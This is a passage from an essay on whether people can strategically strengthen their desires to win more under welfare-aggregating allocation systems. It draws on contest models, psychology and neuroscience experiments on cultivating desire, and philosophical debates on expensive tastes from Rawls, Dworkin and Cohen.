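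Under a rule that helps the worst off first, one defender might be enough to save the wood. If the car park would leave her worse off than anyone would be with the wood, the aggregator keeps the wood, however many people wanted to park. Kaplow's argument doesn't protect against this, because she isn't trying to be content.

### When everyone does it

So far, Ines has gained by strengthening her desires while Tomas's stayed the same. If he can strengthen his too, we need to know where the two of them would stop.

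The model below is not from the literature on aggregating values, but it has the same form as a standard model of competition. Let each person's utility from a share *x* be a·ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An extra sliver of time then adds utility at the rate a/x. Under the sum rule the aggregator makes that rate the same for everyone, so people's shares are proportional to their strengths:

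x = a/A, where A is the total of everyone's strengths.

If Ines has a strength of 3 and Tomas has 1, she gets three quarters of the week. Economists use the same formula for a Tullock contest, in which people put effort into winning a prize. In its basic form, a player's chance of winning is their effort divided by everyone's combined effort. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) analyses a general version with any number of players and costly effort.

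Now suppose each unit of strength costs its owner *c*, in lost evenings and other sacrifices. People decide how strong to become by their original desires, which value a share at ln *x*. Each of them therefore picks the *a* that maximises

ln(a/A) − c·a.

One more unit of strength adds 1/a − 1/A to the first term, since it raises the person's own strength and the total together. People stop when that gain equals the cost, so 1/a − 1/A = c. Multiplying by *a* gives

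c·a = 1 − a/A.

Each person therefore gives up utility equal to one minus their final share. If *n* equal people take part, each gives up (n − 1)/n units of utility and gets 1/n of the week, which they would have got anyway.

With logarithmic utility, losing half a unit is as bad as having one's share of studio time multiplied by e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. So when two people compete, each is as badly off as if the aggregator had taken away 39% of their share. With ten people the figure is 59%, and it approaches 63% as the number of people grows.

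Making cultivation easier doesn't help. If *c* falls by half, everyone's desires become twice as strong and everyone puts in as much effort as before. Anyone who stopped alone would be worse off, because the hours they lost to the others would be worth more than the effort they saved.

People may do even worse than this in practice, because in laboratory contests they usually spend more than the theory predicts. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* cites experiments in which overconfident people were more likely to choose competitive settings, so those who most overrate their power to change themselves might be the first to try. Boudreau and Shunda (2012), in *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, found that evolution in a finite population favours people who overstate what the prize is worth and so spend too much on winning it. If an aggregator gives more weight to stronger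 desires, overstating the prize to oneself would both motivate a person to compete and help them win.

These losses are measured by the earlier selves' desires, and the later selves might judge the outcome differently. In the square-root model, if Ines and Tomas both learn to get twice as much from studio time, each still has half the week but now gets 1.41 from it, up from 0.71. They may be very glad they competed, unless the effort outweighed the gain. If both instead learn to be miserable without the studio, each still has half the week but gets only 0.41 from it. If they compete under the levelling rule by becoming harder to please, each gets 0.35 from half the week.

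So even if the division of studio hours ends up unchanged, a contest in enjoyment could leave everyone better off, while a contest in suffering or fussiness leaves everyone worse off. The sum rule rewards enjoyment and suffering equally if they add the same amount to the value of an extra hour.

### When only some people can

Schelling imagines a population in which only some people belong to a cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When everybody knows who belongs, the members have the advantage in every negotiation because only they can commit themselves.

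The ability to strengthen a desire might be just as unevenly spread. Ines had free evenings. A neighbour with two jobs and a baby may want the studio as much as she did at the start but have no time to strengthen that desire. Others might not know how the aggregator works, or might think it wrong to take part.

The same logarithmic model shows who loses. Suppose 100 residents share the studio, and everyone starts with a desire of strength 1, which takes no effort to keep. Each added unit of strength lowers a person's utility by 1/12, which is as bad as losing 8% of their share. The table shows each person's result as the share of the week that would be equally good without any effort.

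| Residents who can strengthen their desire | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.49% |
| 50 | 0.75% | 0.16% |
| All 100 | 0.40% | – |

If one person cultivates stronger desires, that person gains a lot and the others lose very little. If ten people can do it, they still gain, and everyone else loses about half of their share. If fifty can, those fifty end up worse off than if nobody had started, but any one of them who stopped would do even worse. Everyone else keeps less than a sixth of their original share.

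The people in this example who strengthen their desires make them about eleven or twelve times as strong, which may be more than anyone can manage. If people could strengthen their desires only by less than that, the damage would be smaller. For example, if nobody could more than double their desire, all 100 residents would double it, and each would end up with the equivalent of 0.92% of the week.

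The outcome also depends on how much utility each person loses by strengthening a desire. In the earlier case where two people both lose utility for every unit of strength, suppose Tomas loses four times as much per unit as Ines. In the resulting balance, her desire is twice as strong as his and she gets two thirds of the week, even though he loses twice as much utility in total.

The advantage grows with the square root of the ratio between the efforts each side needs to strengthen a desire by the same amount. A digital mind that could edit its own desires with 1/10,000 of the effort Tomas needs to cultivate his would end up with desires 100 times as strong. If the aggregator counted them on the same scale as his, the digital mind would get 99% of the week.

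## Can people make themselves want things more, and would a brain reading show it?

In the contest among 100 residents, some people made their desires eleven or twelve times as strong. No psychologist has produced an increase close to that by asking volunteers to try, but experiments have produced smaller ones, a few of which lasted for months.

Most of this research uses snacks, because a hungry person wants a chocolate bar and an auction can measure how much. The subject gets a few dollars and bids the most they would pay for the bar. A computer picks a price at random. If the bid is above the price, the subject buys the bar at that price, and otherwise they keep the money. The bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the bar is worth to them. If the bids go up, the desire really has grown, at least compared with the desire for money.

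### Working up a craving

In *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) took three minutes to raise people's desire for a snack. They asked 44 people who hadn't eaten for four hours to bid on 15 snacks, and then to uncover a tray holding a Snickers bar, a bag of Cheetos or a can of Coke. Each person opened the snack, smelled it and recalled the last time they had eaten or drunk it, but did not taste it. Afterwards, their bids for that snack were 66 cents higher on average, a rise of 38%, and its typical rank among the 15 snacks rose from eighth to fourth.

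The craving was quite specific. Bids rose by 26 cents for the other snack each person considered most similar and hardly moved for the least similar one. The craving also faded, and at the rate bids were falling, they would have returned to normal in just under two hours, though the experiment covered less than half of that decline.

A second experiment, with 45 other people, tested how a craving changes the value of different amounts. They bid on one, two, three, five or eight units of a snack, and Konova and colleagues fitted each person's bids to the formula ωqᵅ, where *q* is the number of units. This has the same form as a√x, the formula for studio hours. The craving raised ω, which corresponds to Ines's *a*, but barely changed α, which controls how quickly returns diminish. So it multiplied the value of every amount by roughly the same factor, which is the kind of change the sum rule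 rewards.

Suppose Ines could do the same with the studio. Her desire would rise from 6 to about 8.3, above Tomas's 7, and if it faded at the same steady rate as the bids, she would stay ahead of him for a little over an hour. She would only need a good guess about when the system would measure her, instead of a year of painting. But nobody has tried this with a studio, and the desire for one may not behave like the desire for a snack.

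The method seems to work only on a desire that people already have. The same changes did not appear when Konova and colleagues used a less tempting food or only showed people pictures. *Reversing food preference through multisensory exposure* makes the related point that someone who dislikes savoury food probably won't start to crave a savoury snack just because an experimenter puts one in front of them.

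Konova's subjects were not asked to want anything, but those in Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues' *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control* (2012) were. In that study, 26 hungry people bid on snacks in a brain scanner while trying to increase their desire to eat, trying to suppress it, or acting normally. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, had also worked on the experiment that scanned people's valuations of a shared good. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Healthy Decisions are Hard to Make* (2012), he said the team had expected effort to strengthen or weaken a single signal from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity in this region behind the forehead usually tracks how much a person values an option. Instead, people resisting food drew on a second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps with self-control.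 Rangel added that switching between the two takes time and effort, so it might not happen when people choose quickly.

This kind of effort seems to have little lasting effect. In *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) had 50 hungry people rate 270 pictures of food and then decide whether they wanted to eat each one. They responded naturally to some foods, thought about health for others, and tried to reduce any craving for the rest. On a scale from 1 (strong no) to 4 (strong yes), their average answer was 2.3 when they responded naturally and 2.0 when they tried to reduce their cravings.

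About an hour later, they rated the foods again. Their liking had dropped a little more for the foods they had resisted, but the difference was no longer statistically clear once Wilson and colleagues allowed for how tasty and healthy each food was. Tastiness had mattered much less to people while they were making the effort, but afterwards it mattered as much as before. If people had thought about health when deciding on a food, though, its healthiness still affected how much they liked it in the later ratings.

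This experiment tested weakening a desire rather than strengthening one, so it provides little direct evidence about Ines. Still, it is some evidence that reading painters' letters, which give her new reasons to want the studio, would strengthen her desire more than sitting at her kitchen table and trying to long for it.

### Forty minutes of pressing a button

Cue-approach training is a much duller method, but its effects last longer. Subjects see pictures of items on a screen for one second each. Certain pictures always come with a signal, such as a tone, and subjects must then press a button before the picture disappears. They get no reward for pressing it. Later, they choose between pairs of items that they had valued about equally before the training, only one of which had come with the signal.

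In *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* (2018), Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported ten experiments of this kind on 255 people, with a single training session of about 40 minutes. Five of the groups came back later to choose again. The table shows how often they picked the trained item when both items were among those they had liked best. If the training did nothing, they would pick it half the time.

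| What people chose between | Time until they returned | Picked the trained item at first | Picked it on returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1 month | 70% | 67% |
| Snacks, with a visual signal | 2 months | 62% | 57% |
| Snacks, with an unpleasant noise as the signal | 2 months | 58% | 59% |
| Abstract patterns | 4 months | 66% | 57% |
| Abstract patterns, another group | 6 months | 62% | 61% |

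The four-month result could be chance, and about a third of the people in these groups never came back. Still, it is surprising that pressing a button for 40 minutes would affect anyone's choices half a year later. Brain scans from earlier experiments show a change in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people choose between trained and untrained snacks, so a brain reading of that area might well register a real change in value.

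However, the effect is small. Picking one of two items 62% of the time corresponds to a preference strength of only about 0.5 in the formula developers use to train AI models on comparisons. In the first cue-approach experiments, on 102 people, the well-liked snacks that people had trained on ended up worth about 12 cents more to them than similar untrained ones, on a scale that went up to $3.

More practice doesn't seem to help. Salomon and colleagues gave some groups 20 rounds of training and others 12, and found no clear difference. The training also failed with unpleasant pictures, in both groups that saw them. If Ines wrote a program that flashed photographs of the studio at her, she might come to prefer the studio to a room she had liked just as much, but she could not count on doubling her desire by running the program repeatedly.

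### Does choosing something make people want it more?

In some of those first experiments, people also chose between snacks before they bid a second time. When another group skipped the choices, the trained snacks no longer gained a clear lead in the second auction, so some of the 12 cents may have come from choosing.

Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that choosing something makes people want it more. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen object tends to go up and that of the rejected one down.

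In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this would happen even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose Ines rates two mugs at 5 out of 10, but her ratings vary, and on average she would give one mug 5.5 and the other 4.5. If she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes better. When she rates them again, she is likely to rate that mug about a point higher than the other. The experimenter concludes that choosing the mug made her like it more, but the choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings were too rough to show.

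Later experimenters dealt with this by comparing people who chose after the first rating but before the second with people who chose only after both, or by letting people believe they had chosen when chance had decided. These studies generally still find that choosing raises liking, but by less than the older studies suggested. Ines chose painting over choir every week for a year. Each choice may have slightly strengthened her desire to paint, but nobody knows whether such small effects add up.

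### Changing the brain directly

Neurofeedback lets people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to control it. In 2016 Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues used it to change how much people liked certain faces. They first trained a computer to recognise which patterns of activity in the cingulate cortex, a region of the brain, went with liking or disliking a face. Then the subjects looked at faces they had felt neutral about and tried to make a disc on the screen grow by somehow regulating their brain activity. For one group, the disc grew when the activity looked more like liking. These subjects didn't know what the disc measured, but afterwards they rated the faces higher. Another group, whose disc grew when the activity looked more like disliking, rated them lower.

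The study was small and concerned mild feelings about strangers' faces. Its result is still awkward for an aggregator, because the subjects learned to produce the signal the computer was measuring, and their stated liking changed with it. If the building's system told Ines her score every evening, the score could act as feedback, as the disc did in the study.

Attempts to change desire by stimulating the brain from outside have had mixed results. *Virtual reality-based inhibition training influences food-related responses*, a 2026 trial, found that magnetic stimulation did not change people's ratings of how much they craved different foods. *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex influences perceived pleasantness* reports that a weak electric current affected how pleasant people thought food would be.

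Drugs can strengthen desires far more. Some people who take medicines that imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn from rewards and pursue them, begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Doctors prescribe these medicines for Parkinson's disease, among other conditions, and the compulsion often goes away when the patient stops taking them. So a physical cause can make a desire strong enough to take over a person's life. But patients can't choose which desire grows, and somebody who took such a drug to win a studio might well become a compulsive gambler instead.

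### Acquired tastes

Ines used the slowest method, painting every evening until she loved it. Almost everyone has acquired a taste in a similar way, for coffee, olives or difficult music, and the taste can last for life.

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) offers an economic theory of how this works. In the theory, people want the appreciation they get from music, not music as such. Their appreciation, M(t, S), depends on the time they spend listening, *t*, and their stock of skill and experience, *S*, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of capital and economists now usually call consumption capital. Listening adds to *S*, and a larger *S* increases the appreciation people get from each further hour of listening.

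Stigler and Becker used this to argue that tastes hardly change. The music lover wants appreciation as much as ever, but can now produce it more easily. On this account, Ines's year of painting left her tastes the same and made her better at turning studio hours into something she always wanted. An aggregator following the sum rule would treat her the same whether her tastes or her skill had changed, since the rule depends on how much she gains from an extra hour.

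In Stigler and Becker's theory, each dose of heroin instead reduces the stock, so the user needs more of the drug for the same euphoria. They call this a harmful addiction, and music a beneficial one. These two kinds of addiction match the two kinds of change that aggregators reward. Ines would gain under the sum rule from a habit that works like music, and under a levelling rule from one that works like heroin.

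Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could directly prove that tastes stay constant. Their model also doesn't specify how fast the stock grows. That would be hard to learn by watching people who take up painting, because those who keep it up for a year are mostly the ones it suited from the start. They note that a larger stock takes more investment to maintain, which suggests that Ines would have to keep painting to keep her desire at 9.

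Franklin, Ashton and colleagues reach a similar view from psychology in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They argue that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, that practice makes activities easier, and that what people do shapes what they want as well as the reverse. This would explain why painting for a year strengthens the desire to paint more than spending the year wishing for that desire. The paper proposes a framework for future research and reports no new experiments.

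In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt that such a plan can succeed. He described states that people can reach only as a by-product of aiming at something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and nobody becomes spontaneous by working at it. If loving painting is like this, Ines can't come to love it by trying to.

But she can aim at something close to this. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to take holy water and have masses said, and to let belief follow. Elster thought this works for belief only if the person eventually forgets how it began, because it is hard to keep believing something you remember adopting for its benefits. Desires seem easier in this respect, since many people who took up running to lose weight now love it and still remember why they started.

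Ines might spoil the plan by paying attention to the result. If she asks herself every evening whether she wants the studio badly enough yet, she is thinking about Tomas and the system, not painting. She could end the year with a strong desire to win and no great love of painting, and whether that helped her would depend on which of the two the system measured.

### What can a brain reading detect?

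So far we have assumed that the brain reader is accurate. The scanner in Krajbich's experiment was right only 56% of the time about whether a value was low or high, so it would be useless for telling a 7 from a 9.

Alec Smith and colleagues, including Rangel and Colin Camerer, tried something closer to what an aggregator would do. In a 2014 study, they scanned people who were looking at pictures of snacks without choosing any, and used the scans to predict which snacks they would choose later. The predictions were better than chance, even for snacks and people the model had not seen, but they were far from reliable. The team presented the work as showing that the approach was feasible.

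Any such system has to learn from examples of what people want, which come from choices, bids or ratings. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* notes that researchers have found inconsistencies between bids and choices, although a later study found that different methods mostly agree. The paper also notes that there has been little discussion of how the method affects the brain signals. A decoder trained on bids learns to predict bids, so if rich people bid more for a snack without wanting it more than others do, the decoder will learn to predict those higher bids.

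The designers would also have to decide where in the brain to look. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Tusche and Hutcherson (2018) found that giving people a goal to focus on, such as health, changed signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not the overall value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, too, the ventromedial region kept responding to how tasty a food was, whatever people were trying to do.

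So if Ines tried hard to want the studio on the day of the reading, a system might count her effort as a real desire or treat it almost as a pretence, depending on where in the brain it measured. Brain research alone can't settle which is right, because the answer depends partly on what we mean by wanting something.

Decoding has improved much since those studies, but mostly for other purposes. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, first published in November 2025, reports that roughly 90 people had received brain implants over two decades to control devices such as computers and robotic arms. Implants in the parietal cortex, a region involved in planning, have picked up a few words of inner speech and, in one person playing blackjack, the moment of deciding whether to take another card. The company Synchron found a signal that appears just before a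 user selects the wrong thing on a screen and slightly before the user notices the mistake.

Headsets that record from outside the skull detect much less, mainly general states such as alertness, tiredness and anxiety. None of these devices measures how much a person wants something. That might become possible through efforts to train AI models on thousands of hours of recordings from many people, so that one model could interpret a new person's brain. Maryam Shanechi, who builds such models at the University of Southern California, told the magazine that the training data, which is hard to get, limits what devices can decode.

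### Signals that rescale themselves

Even with better recordings, the signals themselves would be a problem. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* describes evidence that cells which respond to value adjust to the options on offer, a process neuroscientists call range adaptation. Cells in the retina adjust to the light around them in the same way, so the same range of activity can cover a dim room or a sunny street.

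As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose a cell in Ines's brain fires 20 times a second for the best option available and not at all for the worst. At first, the studio is worth 6 to her, the damp basement room 3 and no room 0, so the cell fires 20 times a second for the studio and 10 for the basement. A year later, the studio is worth 9. The cell still fires 20 times a second for the studio, its maximum rate, but its response to the basement has dropped from 10 to about 7.

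A system that compared the two responses could detect that Ines's desire for the studio had grown relative to her desire for the basement. But if she had come to want everything three times as much, neither number would have changed. The cell's response depends on how each option compares with the others, much like a scale that runs from 0 for a person's worst option to 1 for their best.

This rescaling is also a problem for the brain itself. If the brain simply compared the firing of two groups of cells, one for apples and one for pears, then offering pears in a wider range of quantities would change how many pears a person would take in exchange for an apple. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* argues that the brain's decision circuit avoids such arbitrary biases by correcting for the rescaling.

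A machine might copy that correction if it knew what options the person had been considering. It could then compare Ines's desires with one another, but not with Tomas's, because the correction works within one brain, and no circuit has ever had to compare her signals with his. The designers would have to supply a way to compare the two people.

Rescaling also gives people something new to manipulate. If imagined options count towards the range, which researchers would need to test, someone who spent the morning picturing a villa with its own studio would show a weaker response to a spare room on the top floor. Ines would then show a stronger response to that room if she had thought beforehand only about options no better than the basement.

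### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that the brain handles wanting a reward and enjoying it in partly separate ways. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar, which researchers treat as a sign of pleasure. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Raising dopamine makes the animals work harder for a reward without showing more pleasure when they get it. The patients who gamble compulsively while taking dopamine drugs may be a human example.

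A milder, everyday example is hunger, which seems to make people want food more without making them like it much more. In *Attentional bias for high-calorie food cues* (2023), hungry people without binge eating rated how much they wanted high-calorie food at 48 on average, while those who had just eaten rated it at 30. The two groups liked such food about equally, rating it 65 and 63.

The bids in Konova's study and the choices in Salomon's measure wanting, so they don't show that people enjoyed the snack more when they ate it.

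The difference between wanting and enjoying matters even more for the sum rule. When Ines doubled what she got from studio time, total welfare rose despite Tomas's loss. If she instead wants the hours twice as much but enjoys them no more than before, a system that measures wanting still gives her four fifths of the week. If welfare consists in enjoyment, the total then falls, exactly as it did when she lied, but this time the reading is accurate and there is no lie to detect.

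Philosophers who equate welfare with getting what one wants could reply that she still gains, though many of them would hesitate to say the same of the compulsive gambler. Designers who relied on dopamine signals would be assuming that the gambler gains too.

It might be safer to measure enjoyment while people are using the studio. This would protect against cravings that lead to no pleasure. It wouldn't stop Ines from learning to love painting, and under a levelling rule it would still reward her for learning to enjoy painting less.

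### How much change would be enough?

To overtake Tomas, Ines has to raise her desire from 6 to just above 7, an increase of about 17%. By comparison, three minutes with a chocolate bar raised bids by 38%. If Ines and Tomas share the hours under the sum rule, even a smaller increase gains her some time. None of these experiments shows people turning themselves into utility monsters, but Ines needs a much smaller change than that.

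Strengthening a specific desire is more useful to her than wanting everything more, and the experiments produce specific increases. A general increase wouldn't help her against a system that compared her desires with each other, and it wouldn't show up in the cells that rescale their responses.

Lopsided contests look much harder to swing by cultivating stronger desires. The 1,000 defenders of the wood could outweigh the 9,000 people who wanted a car park only if every defender raised her desire by more than half. The craving experiment did not produce an increase that large, even for a couple of hours. No evidence suggests that a single defender could strengthen her desire enough to win alone without a drug.

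The evidence is weakest on the most important case, a lasting change that is large enough to win. The craving was large but gone by the afternoon. The effect of the button training lasted for months, though it did little more than sway choices between things people already valued about equally. A year of practice might well produce a large, lasting change, as acquired tastes suggest, but nobody seems to have measured this in people who had a reason to make it work. An experimenter could do so fairly cheaply by giving a few hundred people six months' notice of a prize, telling half of them that it will go to whoever wants it most, and using the auction to measure how much each group wants it at the end.

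## Does a desire cultivated on purpose have a claim on others?

That experiment would show how far people can change themselves to win a prize, but not whether those who succeed ought to get it. Under the levelling rule, Ines made herself harder to please, and the aggregator took hours from Tomas to make up for it. She really does need those hours now, but should Tomas give them up? Political philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1970s: does a society that wants to treat people as equals owe more to those with expensive tastes?

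### Claret and plovers' eggs

In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow, discussing John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperately unhappy without plovers' eggs and claret made before the phylloxera insect ruined most of Europe's vineyards in the nineteenth century. Under a rule that helps the least satisfied person first, society would apparently have to buy the second person's eggs and claret.

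Rawls's own theory avoids this because it compares people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, rather than their satisfaction. People need these goods whatever else they want. Two people with equal shares have no complaint against each other, even if one is miserable.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, quotes Rawls's 1982 argument against giving people extra income because they have expensive tastes. Rawls argued that citizens have some part in forming their own preferences, and that giving them extra income for expensive tastes treats them as "passive carriers of desires". In his view, others may insist that people with such tastes bear the consequences of a lack of foresight or self-discipline.

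Ines had foresight and self-discipline, but Rawls's reasoning still fits her better than it fits many people with expensive tastes, who may have picked them up in childhood. If the building had given each resident an equal share of the studio, her year of work would have gained her nothing.

Cohen found this hard to square with Rawls's opposition to rewarding people for effort. Rawls's reason was that how hard people try depends partly on their natural abilities and opportunities, and nobody can separate that part from the part that deserves credit. Cohen asked why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward, while people who are partly responsible for their tastes should bear the full cost. Ines, too, is only partly responsible for her success, since she had free evenings and perhaps a gift for becoming absorbed in things.

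T. M. Scanlon questioned whether wanting something badly gives a person a claim to help. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help getting enough to eat, even if both require the same sacrifice from others. He argued that the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the interest is by a standard others can share, which a person's own ranking doesn't settle.

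If Scanlon is right, Ines did not strengthen her claim to the studio by making herself want it more. Her interest in having somewhere to paint is equally urgent whether her desire for the studio rates a 6 or a 9. An aggregator that ranked claims by urgency would give her year of painting no weight, and it would not need to know how her desire had grown.

She could still gain from such an aggregator by making herself ill, though few people would go that far for a spare room. If losing the studio left her unable to eat or sleep, her health would be at stake, and giving her the studio might be the cheapest cure.

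May (1995), in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, favours Scanlon's approach partly because it explains why a society should compensate people for disabilities but not for expensive tastes. But the approach requires somebody to decide which interests are urgent. An aggregator built to combine people's preferences as they themselves rank them would no longer do so if it used a list of urgent interests.

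### Louis and Jude

Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) begins with the attractions of equal welfare. Resources matter because of what they do for people's lives, so a society that equalised only bank balances would seem to mistake the means for the end. Equal welfare also explains why a wealthy father might leave more to a blind child than to his other children. But it also seems to favour leaving more to a playboy son with expensive tastes, and most people resist that.

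Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who lives in a society where everyone has equal welfare and, as it happens, equal wealth. Louis deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, so he gets less welfare from his income than others get from theirs. To make welfare equal again, the society has to pay him more and everyone else less.

In *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, Nicholas (1995) goes through the motives Dworkin considered. If Louis only pretends to love claret and spends the extra money on something cheaper, he is committing fraud, which any theory of justice can condemn. If his new taste is sincere, he ends up with less enjoyment than before even after society compensates him, just as Ines does when she makes herself harder to please. So he must care about something besides enjoyment. He thinks a life with claret in it is better.

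Dworkin then asked how the society could refuse Louis. It can't say that he has enough welfare, because by its own measure he has less than anyone else. The only convincing answer Dworkin found was that Louis already has his fair share of resources and is asking for part of other people's. But a fair share can't mean the share that gives everybody equal welfare, because by that definition Louis has too little. Dworkin concluded that anyone who refuses Louis must already believe that a fair share of resources doesn't depend on how much welfare people get from it.

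A second character, Jude, supports the same conclusion. Suppose other people need 100 a week for an average level of welfare, but Jude once needed only 40, so he received 40. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights, and now he needs 70. Jude chose his taste as freely as Louis did, yet it seems harsh to refuse him the fare to Spain. In *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, Clayton (2000) explains that Dworkin used Jude to cast doubt on the importance of choice. Louis wants more than an equal share of resources, while Jude would still have less than one.

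Ines might be in Jude's position. If she had started out twice as easy to please as Tomas, the levelling rule would have given her only a fifth of the week. If she then spent a year deliberately becoming as demanding as he is, with the system in mind, her share would rise to half. Tomas would lose hours, but it is hard to see why those hours were rightfully his.

In the story so far, Tomas and Ines each start with half the week. On Dworkin's view, Tomas may keep his half, and Ines may want whatever she likes as long as she manages with hers. Equal shares are harder to define when people want different things, and Dworkin proposed an imaginary auction to deal with this.

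Dworkin also argued that we can't tell which regrets should count until we know what share of resources is fair. He imagined Jack and Jill, who have equal resources and enjoy their days about equally. Jack believes he could explain the origin of the universe if he had unlimited resources, so his actual life seems to him only a fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no such dream. Dworkin saw no reason to take anything from Jill to bring Jack closer to his dream. In his view, Jack can reasonably regret lacking what he was entitled to, but not lacking an unfairly large share.

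By this argument, Ines's regret at having only half the week doesn't count unless she was entitled to more. The argument is most convincing for judgements about how well a life is going, and less so for misery, which hurts whether or not it is reasonable.

Cohen granted that the idea of reasonable regret requires a theory of fair shares, but he saw no reason why that theory had to be about resources. Shares might be fair when they give everyone an equal chance of welfare.

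### Choice and luck

Richard Arneson defended a view of that kind in 1989. He imagined a person's possible lives as a tree that branches at every choice, with each path marked by how well that life would satisfy the person's preferences. People have equal opportunity for welfare when their trees offer equally good prospects. If Louis then takes a path that leaves him with less welfare than others, nobody has to make up the difference.

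Cohen rejected compensation for Louis as firmly as Dworkin did, but for a different reason. He thought egalitarians should object to people suffering from bad luck they couldn't have avoided, and to people taking unfair advantage of one another. On this view, Louis's trouble isn't bad luck, because he chose to develop his expensive taste, so society shouldn't pay for it.

The two reasons lead to different answers for people who didn't choose their tastes. In Cohen's example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and can't help it, but he loves photography, which he can't afford. On Dworkin's view, Paul has no complaint, because he can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, just as communities already subsidise leisure facilities.

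Cohen also counted both resources and welfare as advantages, and wanted everyone to have equal access to advantage. On his view, Jude should get most of what he wanted. Jude would still have fewer resources than other people and no more welfare, so he wouldn't be getting too much, but he should accept somewhat less than a full share because he is so easy to please.

The table shows what each view implies for these characters, and for Ines after she makes herself half as easy to please as Tomas under a levelling rule.

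| View | Louis | Paul | Jude | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | Pays for his claret | Pays for his photography | Pays for Spain | Four fifths of the week |
| Equal resources | No extra | No extra | A full equal share, to spend as he likes | Half the week |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | No extra | Pays for his photography | Keeps him poor | Half the week |
| Equal access to advantage | No extra | Pays for his photography | Pays for Spain, out of slightly less than a full share | Half the week |

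Ines gets the extra hours only under equal welfare, and Cohen's reasons for refusing them are stronger in her case than in Louis's. Cohen thought that choices could be more or less genuine, and that the more people knew when they chose, the less they could complain afterwards. Louis may not have realised what his taste would cost, but Ines had to know that a stronger desire would get her more hours, or her plan could not have worked. People who cultivate a desire strategically therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse.

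Unequal free time is a further problem on Arneson's account, which compares the decision trees people face. If cultivating a desire gains people hours, anyone with free evenings has a valuable option that a neighbour with two jobs and a baby lacks, so their opportunities were unequal before either of them chose anything.

Scanlon doubted that it matters whether a person chose a desire. As Cohen reports, Scanlon pointed out that the same intense interest could come from a deliberate decision or a series of chance encounters, and thought its claim on others would be equally strong either way. An interest that people can choose whether to develop is one they might never have had, and Scanlon took this to show that it isn't central to human life. Cohen replied that religion is urgent for those who have it, though many people live without one. He also imagined two people with the same costly interest,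 which neither can now get rid of. One developed it knowing the cost, and the other acquired it by chance. Cohen thought the second had the stronger claim.

Ines might have come to want the studio after taking up painting for its own sake, or after taking it up to beat Tomas. Scanlon would give her the same claim in both cases. Cohen would favour her more if she had no such plan.

Dworkin later replied to Cohen that even cultivated tastes come from desires people didn't choose. Louis cultivated a taste for claret because he already wanted to be someone who appreciates fine things, and he never chose to want that. If society should pay for tastes that people didn't choose, it should pay for Louis's too, so Cohen's view amounts to equality of welfare.

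This reply excuses too much, because people can be responsible for how they pursue a wish they never chose to have. Ines didn't choose to want the studio at 6, and everything she did that year followed from wanting it. If she had faked a stronger desire, that lie would have followed from the same wish, but nobody would say that telling it was just her bad luck.

### Why Ines is different from Louis

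Louis wants a better life, and he might well keep drinking claret if he had to pay for it himself. Any extra money from society is a side effect. Ines wants the extra hours, and she would have kept going to choir if the designers had convinced her that the system would ignore any change in her desires.

She falls somewhere between the sincere Louis and the fraud who only pretends to love claret, because she really has the desire but, like the fraud, set out to get a larger share.

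Cohen didn't blame people for developing expensive tastes, but he thought nobody else should have to pay for them. He gave the example of a man who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Cohen thought that making other people cover this waste would place an exploitative burden on them. Ines is harder to excuse than someone who is merely lazy, because she intends Tomas to lose out and her plan works only if he does.

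Even a defender of equal welfare can object to what Ines did. Nicholas argues that society should compensate people for expensive tastes, but has doubts about one version of Louis. In that version, society tries to equalize everyone's enjoyment, but Louis cares more about something else, so he lets his enjoyment fall to get money from society to pursue it. Nicholas suggests that Louis may be taking advantage of the others. The Ines who wants to finish a mural for the hospital does the same thing when she gives up contentment in exchange for hours.

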